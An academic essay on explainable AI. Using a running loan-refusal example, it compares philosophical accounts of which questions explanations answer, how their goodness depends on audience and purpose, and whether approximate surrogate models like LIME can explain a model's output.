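Here, "why" means "which regularity in the world has the model picked up?" In a well-known story that is probably untrue, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, but the photographs of friendly tanks all showed sunny weather and those of enemy tanks all showed clouds. The answer to "what" is that the network sorted the photographs correctly, while the answer to "why" is that the weather differed, which a heatmap highlighting the sky could have revealed.

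Zednik illustrates "how" with a study by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A network could work out the inner brackets first, in which case it should hold −1 just after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, in which case it should hold 6. Both strategies end at −1, so the final answer doesn't show which one the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read intermediate values from the first one's internal activity, and these values fitted the running total better than the brackets-first strategy.

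People other than engineers may also need to know where a computation happens. Ana, for example, might want to know which country's laws apply to her data. After a crash, investigators might need to find the chip that stored a self-driving car's last few seconds of data.

Zednik's way of matching questions to roles is less convincing. Zednik says applicants need answers about their actual income, not the variable that represents it in the system. But a typing error can make the two differ, and then the applicant needs to know that the system has the wrong figure. Regulators also sometimes need to ask more than "why". To investigate McDonnell's case of the short contract, they would need to know how the program worked. In the conclusion, Zednik himself names regulators alongside developers as people who ask how a system works.

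### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, began with the explanation methods that already existed and worked out which questions each could answer. They took several question types from earlier research on context-aware systems, which are programs that respond to things like a user's location or activity. This gave them six categories:

- how the model works overall
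- why it made this prediction
- why it didn't make a different one
- what it would predict if the input changed
- how the input would have to change to get a different prediction
- how much the input could change without affecting the prediction

They added three more, about the model's training data, its output and its performance.

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different products. The practitioners listed the questions users asked about a product, then went through cards showing the categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 questions as too specific, such as a request for an article's summary. They grouped the remaining 24 into a category called "Others", which includes questions about how the system changes over time,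 what its terms mean and what results other people have had.

Questions about a particular decision came up for every product, and the practitioners often ranked them at the top. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom. Only three of the users' questions were about changing the input, but that may be because few commercial products answered such questions at the time. One practitioner described how LIME, a feature attribution method, might attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut. That answer to a why-question led the practitioner to ask a what-if question, whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

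The bank was a sensible starting point, though its categories partly reflect what the algorithms of 2020 could do. It also rests on what designers at one company reported about their users, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), proposed a design process that starts from users' questions and uses a guide to find methods that can answer them. The researchers tried it on a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

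### Three meanings of "how"

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations into three families. An attributive explanation answers what-questions and why-questions by giving the details of the system, and of the information it was given, that led to the outcome. A contrastive explanation answers why the system didn't produce some other outcome, or what it would have produced from different information. An actionable explanation answers how to change the system so that it produces a desired outcome from the same information.

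Their running example is a telecommunications network that AI programs manage. Suppose one of these programs can't find a route for the traffic that meets all its constraints. An actionable explanation would be that it could find one if the operator allowed more steps along the route.

Telling Ana to earn 40 is a contrastive explanation. It isn't actionable in this sense because it involves changing her information, not the lender's system. An actionable explanation would be that if the lender changed the weight on debt from −3 to −1, which Ana couldn't do herself, she would score 60 − 10 = 50 and get the loan.

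"How" can mean at least three things. Zednik uses it to ask for the steps of a computation, Čyras and colleagues to ask for a change to the system, and Liao and colleagues to ask about both the model's overall logic and changes to the input. A designer whose users keep asking "how" still has to find out what they want to know.

### Which answers teach people most?

In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions in a controlled study with more than 200 people. Participants saw examples of what a system did, along with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of their understanding. People who saw answers to "why" understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who saw answers to "why not" understood it less well but still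 performed adequately.

This is a reason to include an answer to "why" when nobody knows what the user will ask, but it doesn't show that such an answer is better for someone with a different question. Lim and colleagues measured how well people understood the system, not whether they found out what they wanted to know. If Ana only wants to know what would happen with an income of 35, a what-if answer tells her immediately.

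### Eleven questions about Ana's refusal

The first nine rows of this table use the question bank's categories. The last two use Zednik's "where" and the change to the system that Čyras and colleagues call actionable. The accuracy rate and the data centre are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Kind of question | Question | Answer | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | The lender's past loans | Records of the training data |
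| Output | What does a score of 30 mean? | Refusal, because it is below 40 | The lender's rules |
| Performance | How often is the model right? | For 90% of past loans | A test on loans not used in training |
| How, overall | How does the model score people? | Twice income, minus three times debt, plus 10 for two years or more in the job | The formula, or a surrogate model if the formula is too complex |
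| Why | Why did Ana score 30? | Income added 60, debt took away 30 and employment added nothing | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't she get the loan? | Her income was 30 and not 40 | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if she owed 5? | She would score 45 and go to a reviewer | Running the model again |
| How to get another result | How low would her debt have to be for approval? | About 3.3 | Search for a counterfactual |
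| How to keep the same result | How much more could she earn and still get a refusal? | Anything less than 5 more | A rule that covers her case |
| Where | Where does the lender process her data? | In a data centre in Ireland | Hosting records |
| How to change the system | What change to the model would get her approved? | A weight of −1 on debt | A search over the model's weights |

One method can answer several questions, as counterfactuals do here. The lender can answer some questions without an explanation method, by checking its records or testing the model.

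### Does an accuracy rate explain anything?

One could object that several of these answers inform Ana without explaining anything to her. The accuracy rate is the clearest case. It is the same for Ana and Ben, so it can't help her understand why the lender refused her and approved him.

Liao and colleagues call the answers about input, output and performance "descriptive information", and include them because they take explainability to cover everything that makes a model transparent and understandable. Philosophers usually want a narrower notion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories differ on where to draw the line between explaining and merely describing. Hempel wrote that his models weren't meant to cover explaining the rules of a contest or how to bake a Sacher torte. Telling Ana that the lender refuses scores below 40 is much like explaining the rules of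 a contest, which is an ordinary sense of "explain" but not the one Hempel was analysing.

Achinstein's theory is broader, but it doesn't count every answer as an explanation. The speaker has to intend the answer to make something understandable. If Ana asks how often the model is right and a clerk replies "90% of the time", the reply is rather like answering "How are you?" with "I am fine". The clerk gives her the fact she asked for, but it's hard to say what it helps her understand.

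The what-if answer in the table is less clearly an explanation. Buijsman wouldn't count it as one without a general rule, but Ana could still use it to judge how much her debt matters.

An accuracy rate can explain other things, however. Suppose the model is right about only 60% of the people who score between 40 and 49. That could explain why the lender sends their applications to a human reviewer. The 60% would also need explaining, perhaps by how few of the lender's past borrowers had such scores. The objection holds against a lender that offers its accuracy rate as the explanation of Ana's refusal, but it isn't a reason to keep the figure from her.

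The practitioners Liao and colleagues interviewed had a more practical complaint, that people don't know what to do with an accuracy figure. They thought users wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose and what kinds of mistakes it made. Doctors, for example, will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour. Ana might find it more useful to learn that the model tends to underrate people who have recently changed jobs. That would give her a reason to ask for a human review, though it wouldn't explain how the model arrived at 30.

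## Does a good explanation depend on who receives it?

"The applicant scored 30" explains why the lender refused Ana well enough to a loan officer, who knows that the lender refuses anyone who scores below 40. Ana doesn't know the cut-off, so the same sentence is no use to her, even if she and the officer asked the same question with the same foil in mind. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can call an explanation good without saying who it is for. The obvious objection is that any explanation would then count as good if the listener found it convincing.

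### Explanation as communication

We say that a cold explains a sore throat, that the germ theory explains infections, and that a doctor explains how a vaccine works. Philosophers disagree about which of these uses is basic. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) take the third as basic. They treat an explanation as an act of communication, in which an explainer gives an audience information so that the audience gains some relevant understanding. This is close to Achinstein's view, but Nyrup and Robinson focus more on what makes an explanation good. They hold that an explanation is good to the extent that it would produce this understanding in the right circumstances, for instance if the listener paid attention.

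They use "understanding" to mean the ability to draw inferences. Someone might learn from a textbook that a computer's hard disk stores its programs and that overheating can break components. If their computer then stops working and it never occurs to them that the disk may have broken, or to look for a source of heat, we would hesitate to say that they understand computers. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. Mo can truthfully say that he understands his fridge when he only means that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it, because he now needs to repair it.

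Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability has five variables:

- the context, which is the conversation in which somebody claims that something is or isn't explainable
- the phenomenon, such as a model or one of its predictions
- the explainer, which can be a person or a program
- the audience
- the purposes that matter in that conversation

A phenomenon is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience what it needs to make the inferences a given purpose requires. The question of how explainable a model is has no definite answer without a specified audience and purpose.

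The people discussing explainability set the purposes, and they may not include the explainer or the audience. Zednik started from what people in each role want to know. Nyrup and Robinson think this approach hides some disagreements, because people also argue about what an audience should be able to do. Ana may only want the loan, but a campaigner could say that the refusal isn't explainable until she can check it for discrimination. If the lender replied that this is none of her business, the disagreement would be about ethics, not the model.

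An analyst assessing a claim that a system is explainable should ask who needs to understand the system and for what purpose, which inferences that purpose requires, what information would support those inferences, and who will supply it. The best remedy may be a simpler model or training for the audience. Nyrup and Robinson also say that the information doesn't have to be an explanation *of* the system, so they define something slightly different from an explanation of an output.

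### Predicting who will regain consciousness

Their test case is a 2018 model by Song and colleagues that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on outside data, including patients from a second hospital. Eight of the patients who later woke had received scores below 7 from doctors on a 23-point scale. A score of 7 was the legal threshold for a family to withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of the eight.

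Song and colleagues said that the model had "good interpretability" and could reassure doctors and scientists about its predictors. They had some grounds for this, since the model is a linear function of nine inputs and is about as easy to read as the lender's formula. Three inputs are clinical facts, such as the patient's age, and the other six describe activity in particular brain areas and connections between them. Earlier studies had linked some of these areas to consciousness.

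Nyrup and Robinson list five things that can make a model hard to explain. The explainer may keep information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, or the model may be too complex to reason about. The other two concern how the model connects to the rest of what people know. For example, a system might predict congestion at a junction using a simple rule about a group of pixels in camera images. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can relate them to anything on the roads, which Nyrup and Robinson call a poor semantic mapping. If the pixels all show a car park across town, people can tell what the rule refers to but may lack the domain knowledge about the city's traffic to see why it works.

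The brain model is simple and has a good semantic mapping. Nyrup and Robinson judge it highly explainable for scientists who want to compare its predictors with earlier research. These scientists don't need to know why every correlation holds, since the research partly aims to find unexplained correlations.

A doctor deciding whether to use the model in a new hospital needs more. Suppose the patients there differ from those in the study, and the doctor has to decide without running new tests. One of the model's main predictors is activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas. Neuroscientists disagree about what this activity means, and childhood poverty, meditation, depression and antidepressants can all affect it. If these are more common among the new patients, the predictions could fail, perhaps only for some of them. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is not fully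 explainable for this purpose, though the doctor can work out some of the risks.

They reach the same conclusion about doctors treating individual patients. A blood test might measure an enzyme that correlates with recovery. One patient might have a model score of 18 and a negative blood test, while another has a score of 13 and a positive test. To decide who should have priority for treatment, the doctor must know whether the score and the test result are independent evidence. If the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, a positive test adds little to a high score. Some of the skill of interpreting a model's output may come only with practice. One hospital that used a model to detect sepsis had two specially trained nurses monitor the output and translate it into actions for the medical specialists.

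The case is a good reason to distrust the unqualified claim that a model is interpretable, because the same nine-input formula can be judged interpretable for one purpose and not for another. But the knowledge the doctors lack is about brains. One could say that the model is perfectly explainable and neuroscience is incomplete, following Freiesleben and König's distinction between a prediction and the thing it predicts. Nyrup and Robinson could answer that this doesn't much help a doctor who can't tell when to rely on the model. That's fair, though it means that no XAI method could make the model fully explainable in their sense.

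### Two listeners with different beliefs

Two people may need different facts even when they want an explanation for the same purpose. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations. They argue that a definition of a good explanation must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could include.

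Suppose Ana's brother Dan and her friend Eve both ask why she didn't get the loan. Dan used to work for the lender and knows the formula, but he thinks Ana has paid her debt down to 3 thousand, so he expected her to score 60 − 9 = 51. Eve knows all Ana's figures from her form, but she thinks the lender deducts one point per thousand of debt, not three. She expected a score of 60 − 10 = 50, which would also have been enough.

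Ana would have got the loan if she had owed 3 thousand instead of 10, or if the lender had deducted one point per thousand instead of three. Both counterfactuals are true whoever hears them, but Dan and Eve need different ones. Dan is certain of the three-point rule but thinks there is only about a 5% chance that Ana owes 10 thousand, so he needs to hear about the debt. Eve is certain of the debt and needs to hear about the rule. If each were given the other's explanation, they would learn nothing and still be puzzled.

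Eve's case also shows that the facts an explainer can choose from must include rules. Eve already knows all of Ana's figures, so an explainer limited to those would have nothing to tell her. The least expected fact can also be hard to convey. If Dan had lent Ana the money to pay off her debt, he might refuse to believe that she owes 10 until somebody showed him a statement.

Mahon and colleagues hold that good explanations are especially hard to produce for the outputs of large language models (LLMs). A definition of this kind would be difficult to apply to them. The explainer has to know which facts made a difference, but, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. The listener's beliefs are a problem too, because people who typed a prompt already know every word of it and so are in Eve's position. They lack a rule about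 what the model does with the words, and nobody can state it in one line, as the lender can with its own rule.

*Would this change your answer?* suggests a partial solution. Its automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. An explanation does well if it helps predict the results of such edits. In effect, this tests the inferences an explanation supports, as Nyrup and Robinson would want, but only inferences about the model's behaviour, not the computation behind it.

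### Scoring an answer by the decision it leads to

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, model the listener's purpose mathematically. A listener who has a decision to make asks why something happened. He starts with a probability for each way the causes might work. When he hears "because X", he rules out the possibilities in which X was not a cause and rescales the probabilities of the rest. He then picks an action, favouring those with a higher expected reward. A helpful speaker anticipates this reasoning and chooses the answer that will serve him best, taking into account the effort of saying and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose that answer.

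The goodness of an answer m is the improvement it makes:

Goodness(m) = sum of π(a | m) × R(a) − sum of π₀(a) × R(a)

Both sums are over the actions a available to the listener. R(a) is the action's actual reward, π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes it after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability without an answer.

Suppose Ana has savings of 7. She can pay off her debt, which would bring her score to 51 and get her the loan, or take a course that would raise her income to 35, which would bring her score to 40 and only get her a review. The loan counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. With no explanation she would toss a coin to choose, so her expected reward is 0.5. "Because of your debt" and "because of your income" both cite real causes, but the first would lead her to pay off the debt and has a goodness of 0.5, while the second would lead her to take the course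 and has a goodness of −0.5.

Harding and colleagues give the example of a house fire. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not whether the fire required the thatch, the drought, or both, or whether either one was enough. He gives each possibility the same probability. In fact, the fire required both. Bob's own roof is also thatched. Replacing it is worth 0 to him, while leaving it is worth 1 if thatch doesn't cause fires and −1 if it does. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential definition requires an explanation to cite something the listener didn't know, which would exclude "because the roof was thatched". Yet this seems the best answer for Bob, who learns from it that thatch can cause fires.

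The example depends on how reliably Bob picks the better action. Thatch is dangerous in three of his four possibilities, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace his roof without hearing any explanation. Harding and colleagues allow for imperfect choices with a "rationality parameter". If this parameter is 1 and Bob takes what he hears at face value, he leaves his roof alone 38% of the time with no answer, 27% after hearing about the thatch, and 42% after hearing about the drought. The drought answer therefore makes a bad decision more likely, even though it is true.

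Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues then assume that the listener will want to change the outcome in a range of similar situations, and they favour the cause that would let him do so most often. If fires need both thatch and drought, and droughts are common but thatch is rare, replacing a thatched roof will usually prevent a fire. Under their theory, the speaker should therefore cite the rare cause. If either cause is enough for a fire, the speaker should cite the common one. People in experiments show the same preferences.

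The theory has less to offer someone who is simply curious, and Harding and colleagues admit that scientists often ask why without having a decision to make. Even when an explanation makes better decisions possible, people may not make them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) also value explanations by the decisions they improve. They separately calculate the best performance any agent could achieve with the explanation, how far that exceeds what people achieve without it, and how the explanation changes the performance of people who receive it. The full loan formula would do very well on the first measure, but it might have no effect on Ana if she can't follow algebra.

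### Páez's alternative to "explainable"

Páez doubts that opaque models have scientific explanations and prefers to speak of "understandable AI". On this view, whether we call a rule, an example or a diagram an explanation matters little, as long as it helps people understand the system better.

Páez thinks understanding requires more than knowing a cause. In an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming can correctly answer "Why does it happen?" but doesn't understand the warming without some grasp of how the greenhouse effect connects the two. Páez judges whether people have this grasp by whether they can successfully use what they know. People who understand a system can tell what would happen if something changed, and they may be able to repair, improve, profit from or game the system. Ana could show that she understands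 the lender's model by predicting that an income of 35 and a debt of 7 would get her a review, since 70 − 21 = 49.

This means other people can check whether someone understands. By that standard, some popular methods do badly. Páez cites an experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heatmaps helped people very little to predict how a network would classify new images. He also cites a survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on users.

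The standard for a successful explanation varies with the person who receives it. A science student is meant to become an expert eventually, but, as Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't meant to become a computer scientist. Standards also change over time. In the seventeenth century, people found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton they accepted action at a distance.

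Success alone doesn't show understanding, since Ana could get the loan by copying the figures from Ben's form. Páez can exclude this case, because understanding also requires her to identify the parts of the system and how they depend on each other. But Páez doesn't require everything she believes about them to be true, and thinks that a simplified account can be "true enough" for its purpose. This is slightly at odds with *The Pragmatic Turn*, which objects in a footnote that Achinstein's and van Fraassen's theories of explanation lack any objectivity. Páez's own account avoids this objection only if the tests of success are strict enough to catch the errors that matter.

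### Could a persuasive falsehood pass?

Räz accepts that people must be able to grasp an explanation, but sees two threats to its objectivity. One is radical dependence on the subject, where the notion of explanation becomes trivial because the person asking can decide freely whether an answer is adequate. The other is that an explanation may be false. If both were allowed, a false story could count as an explanation of Ana's refusal because she found it satisfying.

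This danger arises in practice with AI systems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit an input to change their own decision about it. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had picked out, but less faithful, meaning less likely to change the decision.

Nyrup and Robinson address the objection with a version of Kitcher and Salmon's astrology example. An AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that if the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, information about the stars would be a good explanation. They compare "good explanation" with "big". A length of 18 centimetres is big for an insect and small for a person, but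 that doesn't make size a matter of opinion. Once we know the audience and the purpose, it is an objective question whether the information improves the inferences the audience needs to make.

Nyrup and Robinson add that a coherent story is rarely the only purpose of an explanation. Relatives normally want a true one, which astrology can't supply. If a hospital did aim only at coherence, we could object that this is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They think this objection is stronger than the claim that astrology never explains anything. They also want to allow that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

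Their definition does say that the audience must draw its inferences "competently". How much this excludes depends on what "competently" means. Suppose a clerk tells Ana that the lender refused her because her debt is a third of her income, and that it approves people whose debt is a quarter or less. The model uses no such ratio, but Ana can reason from what the clerk said without making a mistake. She could bring the ratio down to a quarter by raising her income to 40, in which case she would score 50 and get the loan. She could also do it by paying her debt down to 7.5, but then she would score 37.5 and the lender would refuse her.

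So competence has to mean reaching correct conclusions, not just reasoning well from what one has heard. Nyrup and Robinson seem to intend this, because they say Jill understands the fridge only if she can in fact repair it. The clerk's story then fails for anyone who might pay off debt. It also fails for anyone who wants to contest the decision, because they would end up arguing about a ratio the lender never used. It still passes if its only purpose is to help Ana get the loan and she was always going to do that by getting a raise. It can also pass under Harding and colleagues' formula for goodness, which doesn't require the answer to be true.

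Nyrup and Robinson's other reply is that misleading explanations depend on honest ones, as lies depend on honest statements. Ana would ignore the clerk if she didn't assume he was trying to inform her. Lenders have a reason to exploit that assumption. According to *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog report of a talk, a company has little motive to give the real reason for refusing a loan, because applicants could then make the smallest change that reverses the decision. Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so the company can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but conceals what matters.

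The comparison with lying explains why deception works but doesn't settle what is wrong with a deceptive explanation. A lie is defective because statements are meant to be true, whereas Nyrup and Robinson hold that an explanation is meant to produce understanding, which they measure by the purposes that matter in the conversation. If the lender's managers are talking among themselves and their only purpose is to get Ana to go away quietly, they have no reason under this definition to prefer the truth. The objection to their behaviour has to come from ethics. It seems simpler to require that the information be true as well as useful. We could still think it kind to tell a dying patient a comforting story without calling the story a good explanation.

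Requiring truth brings back the problem of the printout that is accurate but too long to grasp. Räz thinks that explanations must be both true and graspable, and that these requirements conflict. A layperson may have to settle for a simplified explanation, which can mislead if nobody says where it departs from the full one, but listing every departure would make it too long to grasp again. Räz suggests giving people the simplified explanation along with an expert who knows their goals, though this costs more than sending everyone the same letter. A clerk could tell Ana that she owes too much for what she earns, then ask what she plans to do about it. If she plans to pay off 2.5, the clerk can warn her that it won't be enough.

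## Can an approximation of a model explain its output?

The clerk who tells Ana that her debts are too high for her income is simplifying, but can correct her if she draws the wrong conclusion. Many XAI tools also simplify, by presenting a surrogate model, which approximates the original, as an explanation. Usually nobody is there to correct the user's misunderstandings. Some critics think a surrogate can't explain anything because it is false. Its defenders reply that scientists often explain things with false models.

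### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate model that matched the original on every input could replace it. If a lender still needs both models, the surrogate's output must differ from the original's for at least one applicant.

Take a surrogate much like the earlier one about debt: the lender refuses people who owe more than 5 and nobody else. On five applicants, this rule does as follows:

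| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Lender's decision | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 1 | 30 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Ben | 30 | 3 | 1 | 51 | Approval | No refusal |
| Ana's colleague | 40 | 20 | 1 | 20 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Cara | 25 | 10 | 3 | 30 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Fay | 60 | 10 | 1 | 90 | Approval | Refusal |

The rule predicts the wrong decision only for Fay. Rudin points out that a surrogate that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. The error about Fay is easy to catch, because anyone can compare the rule with her letter. Gus earns 10, owes 6 and has just started his job, so he scores 2 and the lender refuses him. The rule predicts this correctly, which makes the flaw in its explanation harder to catch. It suggests that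 his debt is to blame, but he would score only 20 if he owed nothing, and the lender would still refuse him.

Rudin thinks this second kind of error, a correct prediction for the wrong reason, led to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin says it's entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. She would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

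Rudin would rather use models that people can read in the first place. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her preference is hard to dispute where a readable model does as well as an opaque one. But Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, so some opaque models will remain in use.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates that cover every input. It doesn't apply to "With an income of 40, Ana would have got the loan", which leaves out most of the model and is still exactly true. A general rule can also be true if it covers only a limited range of inputs. Among people who earn 30 or less and have been in their job for less than two years, the lender refuses everyone who owes 7 or more. The rule about owing more than 5 is wrong because it has no such limits.

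### Newton's mechanics and a rule about debt

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that most XAI methods produce something closer to a scientific model than to the everyday explanations people give each other. Newton's mechanics is such a model. It is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. Someone who receives an approximation of a lender's model usually doesn't know where it fails, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think the approximation is then incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst.

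They borrow their terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into positive, negative and neutral analogies. The debt rule has a positive analogy with the lender's model because owing more counts against an applicant in both. It has a negative analogy because it ignores income, which the lender's model uses. Someone who can't see the formula doesn't know whether the cut-off is the same for people with long employment, so Hesse would call that a neutral analogy. A user needs to know which properties belong in which group.

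Linear approximations also can't capture how a feature's effect changes with its value, because they give each feature a single weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example of Miller's about someone who believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has three wings, they will assume it has lost one, but if they learn that it has two, they may decide it's a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" describes both responses. Similarly, in the loan model, a second year in the job adds 10 points and a third adds nothing.

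An approximation can be more useful than an explanation of one decision to people who know the approximation's limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare it to a "do it yourself kit" because a loan applicant who has one can ask what-if questions without going back to the lender.

### Which falsehoods are harmless?

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) starts from the same comparison with science but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its main example is LIME, a feature attribution method. To explain Ana's refusal, LIME would make many altered copies of her form and run the lender's model on each. It would then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original, and report which features mattered most.

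Critics object that LIME's linear model computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives a different output, so it probably can't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no room and didn't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases.

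Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Fleisher describes three ways idealisations help. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can flag what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, as the ideal gas law does with the forces between molecules. They can also leave out real influences so that one pattern stands out. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see that sharing food benefits a bat when others return the favour.

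According to Fleisher, LIME's falsehoods help in the same three ways. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Fleisher admits that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. Flagging also depends on what the reader already knows. A physicist knows that molecules interact and can see that the gas law sets those interactions to zero on purpose, but Ana can't tell whether a tool left out her income on purpose or got the model wrong.

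Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a way to separate successful idealisations from deceptive ones. To save computation, a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution. On a view Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, the gas law avoids this fault because it distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

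Sullivan turns this view into tests. Let b be the original model and e the explanation. The first test, called "map", requires

b(x) = e(x) for every input x

The debt rule fails this requirement because of Fay. The gas law would fail a similar one because it is inaccurate at high pressure, so the requirement seems too strict unless it applies only within a stated range. Among people who earn 30 and are new to their job, the debt rule is wrong only about those who owe between 5 and about 6.7, whom the lender sends to a reviewer.

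The second test, "elimination", applies to one decision at a time. If X is the full set of input features, it requires

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant

The debt rule treats income and employment as irrelevant, so the lender should still refuse Ana without them on her form. If a blank income counts as zero, her score falls to −30 and the rule passes, but if it counts as a typical income of, say, 50, she scores 70 and the rule fails. Sullivan knew of no experiment of this kind, and anyone running one would first have to decide what removing a feature means.

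Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP (a popular method based on Shapley values) often fail as idealisations of this kind. In one comparison, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. Researchers have also built models so that neither LIME nor SHAP detects the feature the models rely on most. On this view, even true counterfactuals can mislead, because a tool must choose a few from many and may leave out the ones that matter.

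Fleisher allows more than Sullivan's tests do, since the bat model leaves out factors that make a difference. One could defend the debt rule in the same way, as showing how debt affects decisions while leaving out income. That defence is reasonable if the user is an analyst who knows that income is missing, but it doesn't help Gus, who might pay off his debt without changing the decision.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes "bounded factivity", which accepts approximations if they are presented as approximations and survive rigorous testing. This may not require giving up the strict factivity that Páez defends, because a false approximation can sometimes be qualified to make it true. "The lender refuses everyone who owes more than 5" is false, but "Among people with Ana's income who are new to their job, the lender refuses everyone who owes more than 5, except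 some just above that line" is true and not much harder to follow. Oh defends approximations only as tools for science, where researchers can check a misleading one against further evidence. Gus, however, might learn that an approximation misled him only when the lender refuses him a second time.

### Lemons and vitamin C

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, think that XAI explanations should be testable like scientific explanations. They illustrate the value of an explanation with the history of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons worked against the disease, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic version. People who rely on a surrogate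 that usually gives the right answer are in a similar position to those who relied on lemons, since they don't know when it will fail.

Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, explaining models, from a broad sense that includes using models to learn about the world. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, but it provides no mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do. In cases like this, a method such as LIME might pick out the features of the data that prompt a prediction. Scientists could then propose a mechanism that would produce those features and test it. LIME's output could help scientists find an explanation even if its approximation of the model were false, but Boge and Mosig don't claim that the output would usually be an explanation by itself.

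How to test the debt rule depends on what it is supposed to explain. To check it against the model, an engineer can resubmit Ana's form with a debt of 5 and see that she gets a review instead of a refusal. To check whether large debts make people default, the lender would have to study borrowers. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that the ultimate aim of using XAI in science is to understand phenomena, while in legal settings it is to establish who is responsible for a decision. An approximation that gives biologists a good idea for an experiment might therefore be useless to a court that needs to know why a company turned someone down.

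### When several methods agree

Testing an explanation of a large network's output is difficult because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest looking for robustness instead. First, different XAI methods should give the same explanation in comparable contexts. This idea comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods simplify in different ways and still agree, their result is less likely to come from any one simplification.

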